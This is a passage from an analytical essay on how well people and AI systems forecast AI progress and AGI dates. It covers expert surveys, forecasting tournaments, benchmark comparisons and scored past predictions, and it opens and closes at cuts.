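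The project also moved its averages away from 50%. *Combining multiple probability forecasts using a simple logit model* (Satopää and colleagues, 2014) tested a method of this kind on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The method averages the logarithms of the odds and multiplies the result by a constant. With a constant of 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. The method beat several standard ways of combining forecasts. The project could choose the constant using questions that had already been resolved.

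### AI systems as advisers

In an experiment with 991 participants, Schoenegger and colleagues found that people who had an AI assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate than a control group's. As *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out, people improved even when the researchers had prompted the assistant to be overconfident, but the experiment's design can't show why. The assistant might have supplied good numbers, or it might have made people think harder.

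Liu and Sinchaisri tested a version of the judge-advisor design with 69 people. Participants forecast the outcomes of municipal tasks, saw numerical advice and revised their forecasts. When the advice came from two AI systems, one presented as their employer's and the other as their own, they kept about a third of the weight on their first estimate. Equal weighting of the three estimates would also give a third, so the contrast with the 70% kept in the older experiments may overstate how much more these participants trusted advice.

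The experiment also tested deliberately wrong advice. When the personal assistant's figure was too high, the employer's system gave one that was too low by the same amount, and people's final forecasts became more accurate on average. Deciding how far to defer is difficult because an adviser who expects only partial trust may exaggerate to compensate.

People don't seem to change their beliefs more because advice comes from a machine. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalyses a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, who gave people identical advice on four everyday tasks but labelled it as either human or AI. People changed their beliefs by similar amounts under both labels.

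People need feedback to find out how reliable an adviser is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which participants had repeated conversations with AI assistants that were sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading. Only participants who learned the correct answers adjusted their trust to the assistant's reliability. Someone who asks an AI system when AGI will arrive doesn't get that feedback.

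Relying on AI advice also poses a risk for groups. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI forecasting as a new kind of social influence, because many people can privately consult the same source. If they all adopt its errors, their forecasts will seem independent when they aren't. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) studies a method that avoids this, in which a person and an AI system answer separately and a second person decides if their answers differ.

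### AI systems against superforecasters

The case for deferring to AI systems has become much stronger in the past year. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.0, giving roughly 18% less probability to what happened than the professionals did. In spring 2026, over 99 questions, they scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.9 to 2.4. In the summer round they scored −0.26 (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

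Individual professionals have also lost ground to the bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer. A team of all 274 bots entered in summer scored −12.1, far below the top ten, so adding more bots did not help.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows a similar result. Some of its questions come from databases, and others, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In April 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system scored 75.8. By July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a system from Cassi AI was ahead of the superforecasters' median on market questions, and several systems were level with the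 superforecasters overall. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that only months earlier, the median superforecaster had expected AI to beat this benchmark by 2028.

*Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. It objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for differences between questions. It adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them in teams. These are fair objections to ForecastBench, but Metaculus uses new human forecasts every round and also finds the two sides almost level.

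A separate problem is that ForecastBench shows entrants the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters with the prices they had seen. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. So an AI forecast on a question with a market price may be mostly a market forecast, and someone who averages it with the price would count the market twice.

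According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), by November AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but it was still unclear how far this skill extended to other kinds of question.

### From quick questions to distant dates

Nearly all of these results come from questions that were answered quickly. An experimenter can check an answer about a balloon flight immediately, and the questions in Metaculus's spring round resolved between January and May 2026. Forecasters could see their scores, learn from them and try again. The Good Judgment Project could select its best people only because it had many resolved questions, and it could teach forecasters to use reference classes because elections, wars and treaties have happened before. People forecasting AGI have neither many resolved questions nor past cases to draw on.

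AI forecasters face the same limits. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks their main advantage is that they can base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies and detailed analysis (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). That advantage should shrink when there are few relevant frequencies.

AI progress seems unusually hard to forecast, even over short periods. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI then solved one. A good record in forecasting geopolitics is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting when AGI will arrive. Discussion doesn't reliably settle such questions either. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters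 and AI specialists still disagreed widely after months of debate.

The findings about how to ask for a range probably carry over best, because they depend on how people produce numbers and not on whether anyone checks the answer. A forecaster whose 80% interval for AGI runs from 2029 to 2045 can ask herself separately how likely it is to arrive before 2029 and how likely it is to arrive after 2045 or never. If her answers are 10% and 25%, her interval covers only 65% of her own probability, and she should move its end date later.

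## What surveys of experts say about AGI dates

A forecaster who can't tell which expert to trust on AGI might defer to a large group of them. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel every month, and AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, occasionally invites thousands of AI researchers to take a survey.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute launched its panel, LEAP, in June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its 339 experts as a mix of highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The researchers sought people whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they selected experts for their prominence rather than their forecasting record. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part, and the institute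 reports their answers separately.

The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote reasons for their answers. On some questions they gave a 25th and a 75th percentile as well as a median. For example, the median expert predicted generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, and gave a 75% chance that it would assist with at least 9%.

From these ranges, Murphy and colleagues estimated that 49% of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. The combined forecast therefore has about twice the variance of a typical expert's and about 1.4 times the standard deviation. A forecast copied from one typical panellist would be roughly 30% narrower than the panel's.

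The panellists' own doubt may account for a larger share of the variation, because experts tend to state ranges that are too narrow. If their standard deviations should be twice as large, the share would be 79%. The split is also an average across subjects as different as electricity use and drug discovery, so it could differ for the date of AGI.

The experts disagreed widely on some questions. When asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter of them put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers on average, so a reader can't resolve the disagreement by deciding which profession to trust.

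### When the panel expects AGI

LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question about AGI. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

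For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, if it happened, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

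The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree AGI exists before 2100. Multiplying the experts' other probabilities by 80% accounts for it.

| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it comes before 2100 | Chance without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. This moves the median to about 2057. The 80% interval has no upper end before 2100 because the unconditional chance never reaches 90%. Kokotajlo's median of 2030, from about the same time, is also unconditional, so it was about 27 years earlier than the panel's rather than 20.

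This calculation is rough because it treats the medians of a group as if they were one person's forecast. The expert with the median probability may not be the expert with the median date, and anyone who gives AGI less than a 50% chance before 2100 has no median date in this century.

The years 2039 and 2065 also seem to be the median expert's own quartiles. If so, they reflect that expert's uncertainty but leave out disagreement among experts, much as averaging quantiles does. If disagreement makes up half of the variance here too, the middle half of a pooled forecast would cover about 37 years instead of 26.

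There is also some confusion about the definition. A footnote to the institute's announcement describes AGI as a commercial system that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, without mentioning a limit on cost. Beating the best person is harder than beating the 90th percentile, so a reader who relied on the footnote would think the panel had forecast a more demanding event than it did.

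The panel's opinions had changed only slightly in the nine months before this wave. LEAP asks its members to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

The next wave, which the institute reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy. The 2050 figure dates from May 2026, so it doesn't reflect the progress in AI since then.

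### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP's first results included a mistake that could lead readers to defer to a claim the experts never made. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days and outcompetes any human software engineer. Experts predicted what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Their average prediction for rapid progress was 23%. Murphy and colleagues reported this predicted share of panellists as a 23% chance of that scenario.

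*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that the panellists had not given probabilities. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", and so saw no chance of a majority for it, would answer 23%. So would an expert who saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it and a 77% chance that nobody would. If the answers are expected shares, the chance of a majority for "rapid" could be anything up to 46%, since a 46% chance that exactly half the panel chooses it, and a 54% chance that nobody does, also gives an expected share of 23%.

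The phrase "best match" causes a second problem, because the rapid scenario could be the closest of the three even if AI in 2030 fell well short of it. Even a true probability would therefore have been for a less demanding outcome than the one described.

The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change to its forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. One of the panel's forecasters admitted misdescribing the question too.

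Murphy and colleagues used the 23% as evidence that experts expect much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The later question about AGI supports that conclusion better, because it asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. The answers are still forecasts of a vote, though, and the panel could agree years after AGI arrives, or before it does.

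### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. It published the latest results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Grace still described the 2024 results as coming soon in *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey's methods, so the answers were old by the time they were published.

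For the 2023 round of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and about 15% took part. It offered them $50 each and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk would have less reason to join in or stay away. It randomly assigned participants different versions of the questions, so if two groups gave very different answers, the cause was almost certainly the difference in the questions.

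Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when, for every occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply. The combined forecast for all tasks reached a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, while the one for all occupations reached 10% by 2037 and 50% only by 2116.

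The two forecasts seem inconsistent, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain the 69-year gap by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. But AI Impacts defines full automation by whether such machines could be built, not whether anyone uses them. Respondents may have thought about deployment anyway, or the word "occupation" may have reminded them of jobs that are hard to imagine a machine doing.

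People who cite a single date from the survey usually cite the one for tasks. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), AI Impacts acknowledged that leaving out the answers about occupations biased its headline figure. If each forecast follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, giving the task and occupation forecasts equal weight in a linear pool produces a median of about 2069.

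### Asking for a year or for a probability

The survey also varies the form of the question. Some respondents give the year by which a milestone will have, say, a 50% chance of being feasible. Others give the chance that it will be feasible by a particular year. Both groups are describing points on a cumulative curve, so the form of the question shouldn't matter. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences in framing can move the estimated date by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. (Language models drafted most of their report, and researchers checked and revised it.)

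Each respondent gives only three points on a probability curve, so analysts have to fill in the rest. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts first fit a continuous distribution to each person's answers and then combine the distributions, and that both steps require judgement. The choice of curve matters most for very early dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers for full automation of labour in the 2016 survey were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale fits these three points exactly and gives a 0.15% chance of full automation within 20 years. A straight line from zero today to 10% in 50 years fits the first point equally well and gives 4%, about 27 times as much.

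### What a large sample can and can't fix

In the first survey round, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2061. That date moved to about 2060 in the second round, six years later, and to 2047 in the third, fourteen months after that. The date for all occupations moved further between 2022 and 2023, from 2164 to 2116.

The shifts between 2022 and 2023 are too large to be due to chance, because independent errors mostly cancel out in samples this big. AI Impacts expanded the survey from two venues to six in 2023, which may explain part of the change. The rest must come from researchers changing their minds together, presumably because they had all seen the same new systems. As with the Metaculus forecasts, this points to a shared error, which surveying more people would not have removed.

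A larger sample also doesn't help if the people who decline to answer have different views. Suppose that half of the respondents expect machines to do every task by 2047, but only 40% of the other researchers do. With a 15% response rate, the share among all researchers is 41.5%, so their median date is later than 2047. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested inviting a random 4,000 people and paying them $100 each. This could work better even with fewer answers, because the survey already has more respondents than it needs to keep random error small.

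Grace replies to such worries that a 15% response rate is typical or high for this kind of survey, and that about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. She also compared the people who answered with those who didn't. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to take part and expected human-level machines sooner, so correcting for this would make the forecast date earlier. But the check covers only characteristics that AI Impacts could look up, which don't include opinions about AGI.

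### What a reader defers to

Anyone who defers to "the experts" on AGI has to choose a group of people, a definition and a form of question, and each choice can move the date by a decade or more. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, shows the effect of the group most clearly. It gathered answers from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025, using AI Impacts' definition of machines that can do every task. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of them expected such machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and many were very worried about it. They volunteered for the survey, and its subject probably attracted people who expected a lot of AI progress.

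| Who answered | When | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest's respondents | Winter 2024–25 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2030 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | 2023 | Machines that could take over every occupation | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at most non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
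| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

The median date from LEAP's experts was three years later than the one from AI Impacts' researchers, or about ten years later without the condition. It should have been earlier, because LEAP's experts answered after another two and a half years of rapid progress. Their definition is also easier to meet in most respects, since it leaves out physical work and a tenth of the remaining tasks. Some of the difference may come from the mix of people, because LEAP includes economists and policy specialists, and some from the form of the questions. AI Impacts also told its respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, which should make their dates somewhat earlier.

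The close match between LEAP's experts and superforecasters may not be independent confirmation, because superforecasters routinely look up what specialists think. If they started from published expert surveys and adjusted a little, their date of 2047 adds little evidence beyond the experts' date, as in Goldman's example of people who repeat a leader's opinion.

Agreeing on definitions wouldn't remove the disagreement either. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Grace sees little reason to think the survey's forecasts are highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates. She still thinks they are worth collecting, because every policy on AI already depends on someone's guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed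 people are often better than those of whoever is advising the government.

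## How forecasts have fared against events

Researchers can now score many older technology forecasts and a growing number of short-range forecasts about AI, but they can't score a forecast of AGI's date until AGI arrives.

### Technology forecasts of the twentieth century

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of them, but Open Philanthropy (2017) estimates that about 45% came true. Giving every innovation a 92% chance would have produced an average log score of −1.4, twice as bad as the −0.7 from giving each 50%. Open Philanthropy adds that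 many of the forecasts were ambiguous and that it is unclear to what extent Kahn and Wiener were trying to predict the future.

About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, against less than half in every other field. Albright attributes this to computing's long trends of rising capability and falling cost, which were already under way in 1967 and which forecasters could extend. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, though the data didn't explain why. In that sample, experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so there is no general case for shifting every date earlier or later.

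Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because the scoring differs. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* gives forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020 an average accuracy of 0.76, which is much higher than 45%. It also reports that 89% of forecasts named the right direction of research, but that figure includes directions that had not worked out by 2020 and only remained promising.

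Vague wording is a bigger problem. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can mark this right or wrong without deciding what counts as reliable. Another 1964 forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer would qualify. Precise forecasts can be nearly right and still have to be marked false if the only options are "true" and "false". A 1980 forecast of the world's population in 2000 was 6.35 billion, only 4% above the true figure of about 6.1 billion.

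Most old forecasts also came without probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration, and without a simple rival forecast to show how hard the questions were. Earlier work had found that forecasts reaching more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter ones. Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins (2018) to check at least 400 more long-range forecasts, partly to see whether this held outside technology, but found the results hard to learn from for many of the same reasons. The best-scored forecasts are too short-range to help. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project had horizons of one to six months.

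### Always a few decades away

The writer Charles Platt remarked that forecasts always put strong AI, roughly what people now call AGI, thirty years away. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested a similar saying, that AI is always 15 to 25 years off, using 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of them to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. This made the predictions comparable but discarded any uncertainty the predictors had expressed.

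Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. Experts often disagreed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected lifespan.

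They found the expert predictions indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and from 15 older predictions that had already failed. The similarity to non-experts is a good reason to doubt that the experts had any special skill. The comparison with failed predictions is weaker evidence, because by 2012 a prediction could have failed only if it gave a short wait or was made long ago. And if people keep predicting that a technology is 20 years away, they will eventually be right if it ever arrives.

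A forecaster can reasonably predict the same wait year after year. If she believes in a constant hazard rate with a median wait of 20 years, she should keep giving that median until the technology appears. Under that forecast, there was a 14% chance that the technology would not appear in the 56 years from the Dartmouth workshop to 2012.

Platt's remark no longer fits AI researchers' forecasts of AGI. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median forecast of the wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023, or by three years for each year that passed.

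### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly meant to test whether discussion could settle disagreements about the distant future. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It paid them for good forecasts and for persuading each other.

Few forecasters changed their estimates much. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist's final estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the median superforecaster's was 1%. If both groups had given each other's estimates equal weight, as Elga recommends for peers, they would have ended near 3.5%. They disagreed most about AI.

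Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence by Bayes's rule, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the result. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

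Participants gave more ordinary reasons in the comments on the announcement. One often waited more than a week for a reply, had forgotten the argument by then, and knew most teammates only as anonymous usernames. Another commenter noted that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament therefore shows that written debate among strangers had little effect, which doesn't necessarily mean the arguments were weak.

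### What happened to the tournament's short-range questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the scores. Four of the questions were about AI: its results on competition mathematics problems (MATH), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) and questions about long texts (QuALITY), and when it would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

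| Outcome | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups did about equally well, because the specialists did worse than the superforecasters on other topics. For example, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. The specialists' forecasts for the price of clean hydrogen were also more optimistic and less accurate.

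In both AI and climate technology, specialists expected faster progress in their own field than generalists did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better scores on AI may reflect insight, but a general optimism about one's own field would have produced the same pattern.

Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two trivial rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

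### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasts were closer to the actual results. Epoch AI scored the forecasts that AI Digest's volunteers made around the end of 2024. Some volunteers also gave 80% intervals, and the last column shows how many of those intervals contained the true value.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Intervals that held it |
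|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
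| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right because it combined two opposite errors. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, this was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who responded before the announcement. Epoch AI found that those earlier forecasts were about 30 points too low and that later ones were about 10 points too high.

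The revenue forecast was the worst miss. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If respondents had applied the same growth to the true figure, they would have forecast about $22 billion, which removes roughly half of the proportional error.

Forecasts for 2026 have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected lower scores. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd's above-average forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, but AI had already scored 53% by the end of 2025.

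METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete 80% of the time. Most of the panel expected this to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that length in April. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, and in October that still seemed on track. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

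### The mathematics problem

The largest miss was in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, found with the company's AI system Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof is written in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Todd reports that AI also seems to have solved another of the seven problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September.

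In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would be able to solve a problem of this kind. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. Platt would have predicted that thirty-year forecast. AI solved such a problem less than two years after the survey.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the milestone in the 2023 survey round as solving "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as a Millennium Prize problem. Respondents had to say when this would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Their median answer was 27 years. By this definition of feasibility, AI reached the milestone no later than the day it found the proof, and perhaps months earlier, which makes the forecast look slightly worse.

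The plural "problems" does little to defend the researchers, because by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Alpöge's part in the work is also a weak defense. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A standard that required AI to work entirely alone would be harder to meet, but it could hardly account for a difference of 28 years.

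Other forecasts were better. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. If the chance per year is constant, that implies a median of about 2037, although "substantially help" is an easier standard than solving the problem. In December 2024, the median forecaster on Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* said 40%. That question had no deadline, so someone who expected the next solution in 2060 could have given the same answer. Todd, who was more optimistic than most about AI, gave it a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, which he did in July 2025.

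In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a breakthrough whose timing nobody could predict. They suggested that its age was a sign that it probably wouldn't be solved soon. Gott's rule quantifies this reasoning. Applied in December 2024, when the problem had been open for 165 years, the rule gives a 1.2% chance of a solution within two years.

### Wrong centres or narrow spreads

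Outcomes that miss forecasters' intervals should fall above and below them about equally often if the intervals are too narrow but correctly centred, and mostly on one side if the centres are wrong.

By this test, the recent errors about AI are mainly errors of centre. All four AI results in the persuasion tournament came in above expectations, as did most of the measures that Todd reviewed. The widths in AI Digest's survey were about right on average. Across its five AI tests, 81% of the 80% intervals contained the result, far better than the 39% that Soll and Klayman found when they asked people for a single range. (Giving an interval was optional, so the people who did so may have been unusually careful.)

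The mathematics forecast shows how much a wider spread can help when the median is wrong. Suppose a forecaster in December 2024 had a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 30 years.

| Median wait | 80% interval | Chance of success within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 6 to 150 years | 1.6% |
| 30 years | 3 to 300 years | 6.6% |
| 10 years | 2 to 50 years | 10% |

Widening the interval from a factor of five either way to a factor of ten quadruples the probability of what happened, which would have substantially improved the log score. But to give that outcome a 20% chance without moving the median, the forecaster would have needed an interval from about six months to 1,850 years.

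But she could not have known in 2024 which way to move the median. Forecasters underestimated the pace of AI and overestimated that of clean hydrogen, and the errors in Fye and colleagues' sample were evenly split between the two directions. A forecaster who suspects that her median is wrong but can't tell in which direction can only widen her interval. Looking back at one field, we would therefore call the miss an error in the median, but across many fields such misses show that the intervals were too narrow.

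### Four misses or one

The superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes in the tournament probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000, and the result would discredit the superforecasters' view of AI. But one cause, such as faster progress in language models generally, could have produced all four. The chance could then have been as high as 2.3%, so the superforecasters could plausibly have been unlucky.

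The comparison between groups changes in the same way. Multiplying the four ratios of specialists' to superforecasters' probabilities gives odds of 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour. Taking their geometric mean, which counts the four as a single observation, gives only 2.8 to 1. The right figure is between the two, probably nearer the low end. Epoch AI notes that scores on the tests in AI Digest's survey are strongly correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of ability. Todd traces many of his own errors to a single mistake, doubting that the faster trend that began in 2024 would last.

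### From test scores to the date of AGI

When AI turns out to be years ahead of a forecaster's predictions on a test, how much she should change her AGI forecast depends on whether she measures her error in years or as a ratio. This is the same choice that made ignorance so hard to define. Todd forecast that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, a little over five years ahead, and AI came close in a little over one. Suppose someone had made the same error and had a median for AGI of 2050. Her new median would be 2046 if she treated the error as four years, but 2030 if she treated it as a factor of five.

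She might also leave her date unchanged. Epoch AI notes that Lifland and Erdil disagree less about how fast test scores will rise than about how much those scores matter for AGI. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 were no better at forecasting AI test scores than people who expected it later. The two groups' average forecasting scores were −0.014 and 0.059, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the persuasion tournament, too, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with views about long-range risk.

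Given these results, test scores are weak but still useful evidence about who is right on AGI. Suppose a forecaster with a median of 2032 would have given the FrontierMath result a 20% chance, and one with a median of 2050 would have given it 10%. A reader who had trusted them equally should now trust the first twice as much as the second. The result on famous open problems in mathematics deserves more weight than a test score, because solving such problems is part of the expert work that most definitions of AGI require.

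### Whom it would have paid to follow

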